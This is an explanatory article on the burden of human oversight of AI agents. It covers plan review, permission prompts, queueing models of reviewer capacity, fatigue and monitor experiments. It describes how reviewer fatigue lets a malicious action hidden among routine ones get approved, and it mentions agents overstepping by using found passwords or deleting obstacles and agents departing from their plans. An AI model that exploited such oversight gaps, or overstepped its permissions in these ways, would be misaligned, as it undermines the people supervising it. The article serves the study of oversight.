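# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents: the burden of review and the limits of inspectable intent

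## What overseeing an AI agent involves

Human oversight of an AI agent means supervising it so that someone notices its failures in time to deal with them. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal on a person's behalf by choosing and taking actions through software tools. It can search files, run programs, edit documents, fill in web forms or send messages, and it may take dozens of such actions to complete one request. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to act on, an agent can itself delete a file or pay the wrong account by mistake.

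Companies have usually left users to check what an agent does. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control", that the agent would ask permission before consequential actions, and that they could stop it at any point. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) object that a pause button does not help people who cannot tell when to press it. The time, attention and expertise this supervision requires are called the oversight burden. One proposal for reducing it is inspectable intent, in which the agent states what it means to do, and why, in a form a reviewer can read.

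### From a goal to a result

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as working in a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. The agent's language model acts only by writing requests for tool calls. A tool call is one action through software, such as running a command. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model then either requests another call or writes its final answer.

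Suppose a researcher gives an agent a file of 5,000 survey responses and asks it to clean the data and work out the average wage. The agent opens the file and finds dates in two formats, several hundred repeated addresses and many blanks in the wage column. It proposes to remove duplicates, put the dates into one format, drop the rows with no wage and compute the average. It writes a short program, runs it, gets an error on an odd date, corrects the program and runs it again. Then it counts the remaining rows, saves a new file and tells the researcher that it has cleaned the data and what the average wage is.

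Two decisions in this run could make the answer wrong, and the researcher asked for neither. The program drops people who left the wage question blank, which can shift the average because they may earn more or less than those who filled it in. It also treats two responses from one address as duplicates, which deletes the second adult in a household. Passi and Singh call the space where such choices arise the "goal-plan-execution gap", and argue that users of agents delegate discretion as well as labour. They observe that even in a published paper, the phrase "cleaned the data" can hide judgements about which measurements counted as errors.

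### The records a task leaves

| Record | Who writes it | When a reviewer can see it | In the survey task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent | Before the work starts, if there is a planning stage | Four lines, including "remove duplicates" and "drop rows with no wage" |
| Permission prompt | The surrounding software, for an action the agent proposes | Just before that action runs | A request to run the cleaning program |
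| Written reasoning (also called chain of thought) | The model, though a second model may summarise it | During or after the work, if the product displays it | Thoughts about what should count as a duplicate |
| Log | The surrounding software | Usually afterwards | Every command, the program itself, the error and the row counts |
| Self-report | The agent | At the end | "Cleaned the data", and the average |

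Products also assemble a trace, the display of steps, explanations and results that a reviewer sees. The trace can draw on any of these records.

The agent under review writes the plan, the written reasoning and the self-report, but the log does not depend on the agent's account of itself. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the software saves every message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. In the survey task, the plan includes the decision to drop blank wages but not the rule about addresses, which a reviewer could find in the logged program.

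A reviewer may see only a summary of an agent's written reasoning, or none of it. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* explains that the company's interface never returns the raw reasoning. A different model summarizes it, and for newer models the interface omits even the summary unless the developer requests it.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, and the software normally blocks edits until the user approves. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the user can rewrite the plan, send it back, or approve it and still review each edit individually. xAI's *Plan mode* describes a similar feature and warns that the block applies to the editing tools but not to the command line, so a command can still write to a file while the user is reading the plan.

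### Before, during and after the work

Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering, real-time monitoring and post-hoc auditing, and they find limits in all three.

Steering means deciding, before the agent starts, which folders and accounts it can reach, which actions need approval, and how much of the method to prescribe. The researcher could give the agent a copy of the survey file and tell it to keep the rows with missing wages, but this works only if the researcher anticipates the problem. An agent given little guidance may misread the goal, but a user who spells out every important detail does much of the work that delegation was meant to save.

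Real-time monitoring involves reading the trace as it grows, answering permission prompts and stopping the agent. For some actions, it is the last chance to prevent harm. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic notes that snapshots cannot cover changes to remote databases or deployments. Real-time monitoring is also the most demanding form of oversight, because the reviewer has to interpret the trace at the agent's pace while the plan changes. By default, interactive sessions in current versions of Claude Code start in a mode where a monitor (a second AI model that checks the agent) reviews most actions in place of the user.

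Post-hoc auditing gives the reviewer the whole record and more time, but it happens after any damage is done. Its value depends on checking the agent's method as well as its result. In one test at the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's mean, so the answer fell within the permitted tolerance and passed. The team found the error only by examining how the agent had reached its number.

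A product's design determines how much a person can do at each of these moments. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) describes five roles for the user. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the work and can edit the agent's plan directly. A consultant comments on the plan, and the agent revises it. An approver can read the plan, but only for information, because the agent does not wait for comments. It turns to the approver only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password, or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off-switch. The paper leaves open how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping the agent's requests.

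### What makes up the burden

The burden of review depends on how many items a reviewer has to look at, how long each one takes, how often reviewing interrupts their other work, and how much they need to know to judge each item.

In the survey task, approving each tool call might take a dozen decisions, while approving the plan takes one. But the number of items to review is a poor guide to risk. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, notes that a single click can confirm a destructive operation, and that one command can combine many small steps and carry wider authority over files and networks. A reviewer may be able to skip twenty file reads but need to examine one deletion closely.

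Having fewer items to review may not save time if each one takes longer. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson and colleagues (2025) asked a team of five cooperating agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. A person reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read it and check the two cities. Epperson and colleagues built a tool for such cases that gives an overview of the conversation and lets users return to an earlier point, edit a message and run the agents again from there.

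To answer a permission prompt, the reviewer has to leave other work and recall what the agent was doing, while the agent waits. When prompts are frequent, reviewers also scrutinize them less, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, although some of the difference may be because most single actions are harmless.

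A reviewer also needs enough knowledge to recognize a bad step. "Drop rows with no wage" looks like routine tidying to anyone who has not thought about why people skip the question. The same difficulty arises with overreach, when an agent goes beyond what the user asked for, perhaps by using a password it happened to find or deleting something that was in its way. Anthropic engineers warn that such a step looks like reasonable problem-solving, so the reviewer has to know what the user had permitted in order to object. Passi and Singh list knowledge, observation and control as conditions for timely intervention. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done, and they say that the products they observed mostly supply the intervention rather than these conditions.

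Reducing one part of the burden can increase another. With a plan, the reader has fewer items to review and fewer interruptions, but needs more knowledge to predict from a short phrase what the agent will do.

### Lessons from older automation

Engineers met many of these difficulties decades before language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation removes the easy parts of an operator's job and leaves the parts that designers could not automate, along with the duty of watching the machine. Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.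 An operator who has to take over in an emergency also lacks the preparation of manual operators, who might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the plant.

Bainbridge also argued that people have "an impossible task" when they must monitor a computer that decides faster than they can and weighs more factors. They cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Yet the designers may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

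*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a later paper, distinguishes two ways monitoring fails. Attention fades with time, and operators become complacent, relying uncritically on a machine that rarely goes wrong. Most of the decline in attention comes in the first 15 minutes, according to research summarized in *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions also cannot prevent the related tendency to follow a faulty decision aid or to miss what the aid fails to flag. Telling reviewers to be more careful is therefore unlikely to achieve much,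 and a more reliable agent may be harder to supervise.

These findings apply to some ways of overseeing agents more than others. A person watching a trace scroll past is in much the same position as an operator watching a control panel. The half-hour limit on attention has little bearing on someone who reads one plan at their own pace, though complacency could affect both people.

### The case for inspectable intent

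Bainbridge concluded that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient. Inspectable intent applies much the same idea to agents.

The argument for reviewing plans in advance is strong. A reviewer who reads a plan can stop an error before it does any harm. The researcher in the survey example could read the four lines in under a minute and strike out the one about missing wages, losing no data. Finding the same fault afterwards would mean reading the program and its output, perhaps once the wrong average had already gone into a report. The benefit should grow with the length of the task, because an agent may take two hundred actions based on a ten-line plan. When nobody can reverse an action, only a check beforehand can prevent the harm. Anthropic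 adds that plans move the user's attention from single steps to the overall strategy, where it finds people most want to exercise judgement. Older research also offers some support. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites evidence that complacency is more likely when a reliable aid comes with no explanation of its behaviour.

Reviewing a plan works only if the error is visible in the plan and the agent follows it. The error involving the rule about addresses is not visible in the plan. It is also hard to guarantee that an agent will follow its plan in live software, where, as Chen and colleagues note, some relevant facts emerge only after the agent has begun to act. Checking can also take more work than it saves. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

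Evidence about inspectable intent therefore has to answer three questions:

- Does it save time, counting both the reading and any checking that follows?
- Does it help people catch errors, as opposed to making them feel better informed?
- Is what the agent shows true? A plan should match the later actions, and written reasoning should match what actually led to them.

A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A reviewer can approve a clear and honest plan in ten seconds and miss the fault in it. An accurate plan can be so detailed that reading it takes longer than doing the job. If an agent writes a persuasive plan and then departs from it, the reviewer saves time and feels more confident but misses the error.

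## What capacity models say when actions outnumber reviewers' time

Reviewers can check everything an agent does only if the number of items that need review, multiplied by the minutes each one takes, does not exceed the minutes they have available. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) sets out this condition for patent offices, courts and academic journals, which face a growing volume of AI-assisted submissions, but the same arithmetic applies to agents' actions.

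A session in which an agent makes 61 tool calls is close to the median of 59 actions that *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) reports for a corpus of coding sessions. At 20 seconds a call, reading it takes about 20 minutes. A developer can do that once or twice a day, but 25 such sessions would take more than eight hours. Even then, 20 seconds is barely enough to read a command, let alone think about it. Sessions are somewhat shorter in *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' records from GitHub, which contains 28.5 million tool calls from about 636,000 sessions, or about 45 per session. Reading all of those calls at the same pace would take 88 people a year.

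The minutes per item are easy to underestimate. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, estimated how many drones one operator could supervise. Their estimates fell by up to 67% once they counted the time drones spent waiting for attention, mostly because the operator had lost track of the situation. Even when operators only had to handle exceptions, this loss of awareness cut the estimate by 36%. Someone reviewing agents can lose track in the same way. If a reviewer needs two minutes to judge a request and another minute to remember what the agent was doing, they can handle 20 requests an hour, not 30.

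Falling behind can also create more work. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates developers working with coding agents and assumes that unanswered requests for help slow the agents down, add bugs and make further requests more likely. In the simulation, a team is workable only if supervising the agents leaves the developers some hours to spare.

When the load exceeds the time available, reviewers must skip some items or read each one less carefully. Naito argues that either way they catch a smaller share of the errors. The organization may not notice, because it learns only of the errors that reviewers catch.

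### How long an action waits

Requests can still wait for review when reviewers have enough time on average, because requests arrive unevenly and reviewers cannot save idle minutes for busy periods. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a framework in which software checks each of an agent's actions against declared rules and sends some of them to a person. The paper estimates the delay with a standard result from queueing theory.

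The model has *c* reviewers who share one queue. Requests arrive at random, averaging λ an hour. Review times also vary randomly, and each reviewer completes an average of μ requests an hour. The average number of busy reviewers is *a* = λ/μ, and the share of reviewers' time spent reviewing is ρ = λ/(*c*μ). The queue stabilizes only if ρ is below 1.

Let pₙ be the long-run probability that *n* requests are waiting or under review. In a settled queue, the number rises from *n* − 1 to *n* as often as it falls back, so λ × pₙ₋₁ equals pₙ times the rate at which the busy reviewers finish. Up to *c* requests, this gives pₙ = p₀ × aⁿ/n!. Beyond that, every reviewer is busy, and each further request multiplies the probability by ρ. Adding up the two parts gives:

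- S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!, for the states with a reviewer free
- B = aᶜ / (c! × (1 − ρ)), for the states with every reviewer busy
- Probability that a new request has to wait = B / (S + B)

Textbooks such as *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) list the last line as the Erlang C formula. A request that has to wait finds, on average, 1/(1 − ρ) completions between it and a reviewer, and with everyone busy a completion comes every 1/(*c*μ) hours. Multiplying these gives 1/(*c*μ − λ). Since only some requests have to wait, the average over all of them is:

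**Expected wait = probability of waiting / (*c*μ − λ)**

With a single reviewer, the probability of waiting is ρ. The table shows the formula's results for a reviewer who handles 30 items an hour, and then for faster review and a second reviewer.

| Reviewers | Reviews per hour, each | Arrivals per hour | Mean wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 10 minutes |
| 1 | 30 | 29 | 58 minutes |
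| 1 | 30 | 30 | Grows without limit |
| 1 | 60 | 29 | About 1 minute |
| 1 | 60 | 58 | 29 minutes |
| 2, sharing a queue | 30 | 29 | About 0.6 minutes |
| 2, sharing a queue | 30 | 58 | About 29 minutes |

Going from 25 arrivals an hour to 29 adds 16% to the work but makes the wait almost six times as long. A manager who sees a reviewer coping with 25 an hour could easily assume the reviewer can handle a few more.

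The exact figures depend on the assumptions. In *Queueing Problems with Solutions*, a set of worked exercises, the mean wait halves when every job takes the same time. Agents' requests may also come in bunches, because one task can produce several, which would lengthen waits. The least realistic assumption is that reviewers keep the same pace and standard however long the queue gets, since a person with 50 requests waiting can clear them in a few minutes by approving them all.

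### Refusing what nobody can review in time

Besanson compares the expected wait for review with the reversibility window, the time within which someone can undo an action without mounting losses. If the wait is longer than the window, the review comes too late to be useful. SARC therefore requires default denial, meaning the software refuses any request that no reviewer can handle within the window. Allowing these requests would remove human review when reviewers are busiest.

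In Besanson's example, an agent prepares purchase orders, and a manager must decide on any order of €50,000 or more within 600 seconds. This window is a deadline for the decision, since the order has not yet gone out. With one reviewer and 25 requests an hour, the mean wait in the table is ten minutes, the same as the deadline. *Spatial Prefix Caching for Wireless Edge LLM Inference* (2026) derives a formula for the distribution of waits in computer networks. Applied here, it gives a wait of more than ten minutes for 36% of requests. If the software refuses requests that have waited ten minutes, the queue gets shorter for the others, and it refuses only about 9%. At 29 requests an hour it refuses about 13%, and at 58 about 48%.

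Refusing every action that reviewers don't have time to check stops harmless actions as well as harmful ones. In SARC's procedure, a request that times out ends the agent's run. At a refusal rate of 9%, a task that needs five separate approvals would have roughly a one-in-three chance of failing because no reviewer was available.

Teams therefore have to decide together which actions go to a person and how many reviewers they need. Besanson suggests telling the agent the rules in advance so that it proposes fewer actions that need a decision, and argues that halving arrivals this way helps an overloaded team more than hiring. The formula only partly supports this. Halving 29 arrivals an hour cuts the wait for a single reviewer to about two minutes, while adding a second reviewer instead cuts it to less than one. The better argument for reducing requests is that it costs less than paying another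 reviewer. Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task, so there is no evidence yet of how these queues behave with real reviewers.

### What clearer displays can achieve

With 29 actions arriving an hour, a display that halves review time cuts the wait from 58 minutes to about one. But if the team responds by running twice as many agents, arrivals increase to 58 an hour and the wait rises to 29 minutes. A better display multiplies capacity by a fixed factor, while the volume of actions can keep growing. In Herbold's simulation, documentation can similarly reduce the time needed to supervise each agent, but only by a set fraction.

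Naito calculates how long such a gain lasts. If the load starts at W and grows by a fraction *g* each year, while capacity stays at C, the load overtakes capacity after ln(C/W) / ln(1 + *g*) years. Multiplying capacity by *k* adds ln(*k*) / ln(1 + *g*) years. At 30% annual growth, doubling capacity adds 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

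The same calculation applies to plans. If a three-minute plan review could replace the 20 minutes of reading tool calls, reviewers could cover nearly seven times as many sessions. That would be enough to absorb about seven years of growth at 30% a year, but less than three years if the number of sessions doubled annually. The gain would depend on the plan showing whatever the reviewer would have found in the calls.

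The assumption of steady growth fits some settings better than others. Naito is concerned with institutions that must accept submissions from anyone. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, an increase the trade press linked to AI drafting. A company running its own agents can decide how many to start, so a better display could solve its problem permanently, as long as managers do not use all the time saved to run more agents.

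### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops the assumption that reviewers are equally careful all day. It simulates a reviewer checking 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting a folder. Turan deliberately included many hard cases, and labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the rest go to the reviewer.

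The reviewer's reliability on the *n*th item is:

**r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − K))**

If the reviewer's capacity, K, is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 items. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further item, to 60% at the 45th and a floor of 20% at the 65th.

With this capacity, sending every action to the reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best threshold sends only 64% of actions and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, including some that run with no review at all. Sending everything is worse because low-risk actions use up the reviewer's attention, and late in the sequence the reviewer catches only one in five dangerous actions. With a capacity of 50, the best threshold sends 72% of actions and lets 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when the reviewer sees everything.

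An attacker can also exploit a reviewer's tiredness. Turan simulated hiding one malicious action among routine ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions.

These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to real people, as the paper acknowledges. The formula also has no term for recovery, so breaks have no effect. If K were 125 or more, the reviewer would catch everything, and the best policy would be to send every action for review. The simulation supports the narrower conclusion that additional items can make the outcome worse once reviewers are past their limit. Experiments with people do find that scrutiny declines, but the best threshold depends on how much it declines and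 when.

Some support comes from outside the simulation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which passing selected cases to people improved detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, with the same false alarm rate.

Choosing which cases to pass on is difficult, however. Turan's scoring system could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly all the safe ones. It is also unclear which actions count as dangerous. Three AI personas, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, labelled the same 125 actions and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. One called 87 actions safe and another only 45. Disagreement among human reviewers could be larger or smaller.

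### What people do with less time

Patent examination offers evidence about real reviewers. Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied 1.4 million applications to the US Patent Office in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* Each promotion cuts the time an examiner is allowed per application by roughly 10 to 15%. For applications about artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one.

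As examiners' time shrank, they searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to write. When their time had fallen by about half, the share of applications they granted was as much as 9 to 19 percentage points higher. The additional patents seem to have been weaker, since patents from examiners with less time were generally less likely to be renewed or cited.

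Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through their careers to account for the possibility that senior examiners are more generous people. They also separated the effect of promotion from that of years in the job, because experience might change an examiner's standards. The office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical field. The most senior examiners no longer need a colleague's signature, which complicates the comparison, but not every promotion in the study changed this requirement.

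A lack of time probably pushes people reviewing an agent's commands towards approval, as it does patent examiners, but the size of the effect will differ because an examiner spends hours on a case and a person approving a command may spend seconds. An examiner who cannot state a reason for rejection must grant the patent. A person answering permission prompts is in a similar position if approving takes one click and objecting means working out what is wrong. Besanson's rule of refusing by default reverses this bias only for requests that nobody answers, so it doesn't stop a hurried reviewer from clicking "approve".

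Groups of agents put more pressure on reviewers, because each agent adds activity to follow. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the result oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Complacency and approval fatigue contribute to it, and over time reviewers can lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. The reasoning behind a decision may also be spread over several agents, so no single log contains all of it and each decision takes longer to understand.

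Saturation can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend planting known errors among the items for review and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest comparing what reviewers find under a normal workload with what they find when they have plenty of time. Reid and colleagues draw these proposals from existing research and do not measure how often saturation occurs. The second test would supply the fatigue curve that Turan had to assume.

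### Ways to restore the balance

Reducing the number of reviews usually does the most good, because it both shortens the queue and spares the reviewer's attention. An organization can let low-risk, reversible actions run without review, ask for approval of a plan instead of each step, or have software filter the requests. The danger is that a harmful action may be among those no one reviews. These methods also save less work than they seem to. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that someone still has to decide what the agent may do and check the result afterwards.

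Agents can also ask fewer questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. An agent that lacks a piece of information can search past records, ask the person, or do other work. The method accounts for how much each question delays the other agents' tasks. In 864 simulated cases, it cut total costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. Asking less is not always better, because an agent with other work to do may gain by asking early and working while it waits for the answer. The model assumes that answers are always correct, so it leaves out fatigue, and it covers missing information, not harmful actions.

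Clearer displays and search tools speed up review immediately and require no new staff. They are worth having if reviewers use the time saved to check more carefully. But if a display saves time by leaving out information reviewers need, the queue shrinks and reviewers miss errors.

A second reviewer shortens the queue and, unlike a faster display, halves the number of items each person faces. Reviewers should share one queue where they can. Two people with 29 arrivals an hour each would keep requests waiting 58 minutes in separate queues and about 29 in a shared one. Larger pools reduce waiting further. With 117 reviewers busy 85% of the time, only 6.4% of requests have to wait. But sharing works only if any reviewer can judge any request, and an engineer who has never seen a project may need far more than two minutes to judge one of its requests.

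Sampling a random tenth of actions for review takes a tenth of the time and misses about nine in ten of the bad ones. It is much better at finding recurring faults. If an agent makes the same mistake 30 times, a 10% sample has a 96% chance of including at least one instance. Sampling therefore suits mistakes that people can correct later, such as a badly formatted record, but is a poor safeguard against a single irreversible deletion.

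**Refusal by default** is the only one of these measures that guarantees no unreviewed action will run, provided the software sends the right actions for review. It also limits how much work agents can do. Naito shows that if demand grows at a steady percentage rate and review time is fixed, the share of requests that reviewers can accept must eventually fall towards zero. Repeated refusals give users a strong reason to loosen the rules, so default refusal is easiest to sustain for a short list of actions that are serious and hard to reverse. For other actions, Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when requests exceed the cap.

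## Experiments on approving plans and actions before they run

Capacity models require an assumption about how many bad plans and actions a reviewer stops. Experimenters can measure this number by showing people plans or actions they should refuse and counting how many they approve.

### Editing plans and approving steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an early experiment of this kind with 248 people, who used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, and acted only in a simulation. It wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each step into one action.

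The study compared four groups of about 60 people. One accepted the plan as written and let the agent carry it out. Another could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan. A third left the plan alone but approved, corrected or replaced each action. The last group could edit the plan and also reviewed each action. For every task, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Three of the plans were correct and three had flaws.

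The table gives the results for the people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene in the run.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
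| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varied with the quality of the plan or the result. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because it put two transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of them.

He et al. count trust in any flawed plan as a mistake, but this is less clear for the credit card payment, which the agent usually completed correctly despite the flaws in its plan. The trip plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request, an error nobody could have found by reading the plan.

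Editing plans did not make people's trust more accurate. It raised the share of correct currency exchanges from zero to between 10 and 13%, but it also damaged correct plans. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from about 92% to 78%. Approving individual actions helped most in the trip task, where correct results rose from about 5% to over 20% because some participants noticed the wrong itinerary. Across all six tasks, neither editing plans nor approving actions reliably improved the results. Both made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

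A current agent would make far fewer of these execution errors, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to today's products. The finding about trust is more likely to still hold, because it depends on how people read a plan. Newer models may even make the problem harder by writing plans with fewer signs of trouble.

### Marking assumptions and decisions

A list of steps does not show which steps rest on guesses. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) presents a tool for reviewing coding agents' plans, intended to make those guesses visible. The researchers first interviewed ten people who work with such agents. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or moving straight past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to check the result later. One said they had learned from repeated confirmations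 to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

Waypoint instructs the agent to write its plan in a fixed format:

- The plan lists the code and documents the agent inspected, and the sources it could not reach.
- Each important assumption carries a label for its basis: evidence in the project, a named outside source, a test that will come later, or nothing. If the project contains no evidence for an assumption, the agent must link it to a later test or explain what happens if it is false.
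- Unusual decisions appear with the agent's reasons and the alternatives it rejected.
- Each phase ends with conditions for completion. Most name a command and the expected result, and the rest are for a person to judge.

After finishing a draft, the agent rereads it for unstated assumptions. It also moves technical detail into sections that the reviewer can open if needed. In the survey example, a plan in this format should list "responses from one address are duplicates" as an assumption, if the agent recognizes that it is making one.

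The reviewer can comment on any passage, edit it, or reject an assumption or decision. Whatever the reviewer does not reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this rule because they feared that required confirmations would encourage rubber-stamping. The rule saves clicks, but the tool treats unread assumptions the same way as checked ones.

Sixteen developers tested Waypoint on an unfamiliar bookmark manager. Each used Waypoint to review a plan for one new feature, and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to review a plan for another. Each task ended when the developer accepted the plan, and the researchers then had agents implement all 32 plans.

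Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes in ordinary plan mode. Participants sent plans back 21 times in each condition, but they raised 83 points with Waypoint and 54 without it. Their points with Waypoint were also more substantial. They asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with 6 in ordinary plan mode, and corrected or added to what the software should do 15 times, compared with 7. In ordinary plan mode, more of their requests were about the plan's presentation and steering the session.

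It is unclear whether the extra effort caught more errors, because the researchers did not plant any. All 32 implementations passed every test of the required features, and so did 16 that agents produced without a plan. The tests were too easy to reveal a benefit from either kind of review. They also missed at least one failure, in which an agent working from an ordinary plan left out the planned web and mobile changes. Waypoint did help get participants' requests into the finished work. Agents followed 31 of the 33 commitments that participants added in Waypoint, compared with 11 of 18 in ordinary plan mode.

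These times weaken the case that plan review saves work. The earlier calculation assumed that reviewing a plan takes three minutes and reading the tool calls takes 20. If a plan takes 8.2 minutes, reviewers could cover only about 2.4 times as many sessions, and at 18 minutes there is almost no gain. These averages include time the agent spent revising, when a reviewer could do something else, and developers would probably be faster in a project they knew. Even so, careful plan review seems to save less time over reading the log than its advocates might hope.

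### Why a plausible plan can mislead

He and colleagues attribute participants' misplaced trust to the plans' appearance. Each plan had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote that "the plans look nice" and saw no room for improvement.

An agent writes its plan from the request, so the two usually match, and a match is weak evidence that the plan will work. When reviewing plans, several of the people Felder and colleagues interviewed checked whether the agent had understood them rather than whether the plan would work. One described a plan that relied on a connection the company's network did not allow. The agent had missed the rule, which was deep in another team's documentation. To catch such an error, the reviewer has to know something that is in neither the request nor the plan.

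Approving a plan can also make people less careful later. Another interviewee barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen it in the plan. This works only if the agent carries out a good plan correctly. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 235 of the 717 tasks with a high-quality plan still ended in a wrong result, most often because the agent entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. The failure rate should be much lower now, but approving a plan still doesn't verify that the agent carried it out correctly.

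Waypoint may have increased trust without increasing understanding. Participants felt more in control, trusted the tool more and were more willing to let the agent proceed without further changes (3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for ordinary plans). Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, but participants did no better on a quiz about the project and the plan they had just approved. The quiz had only three questions, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. The additional trust may also have been deserved, since agents using Waypoint wrote more tests and kept more of their commitments. The experiment included no flawed plans, so it cannot show whether participants would have trusted those more as well.

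### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Responding to a permission prompt requires a smaller judgement than reviewing a plan, but reviewers have to do it far more often. Anthropic measured how well reviewers judge these prompts in an experiment it published in August 2026, when it announced that a monitor would review actions by default in Claude Code.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no harm.

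Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the monitor blocked 937 (89%). The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the monitor allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

These figures suggest that a person would add little as a second check behind the monitor. The monitor and testers together would have blocked 943 commands, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the monitor caught but 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to fail on the same cases. A reviewer who saw only a few uncertain actions each day might do better than someone answering a stream of prompts, but the experiment did not test this.

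The comparison doesn't count harmless commands that were wrongly blocked, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmless commands the monitor or the testers blocked in these sessions. The company was also testing its own product and used the result to support a change it was making. These limitations do little to explain why testers approved 86% of commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous.

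### How much of the failure is fatigue

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The monitor's performance did not change with session length.

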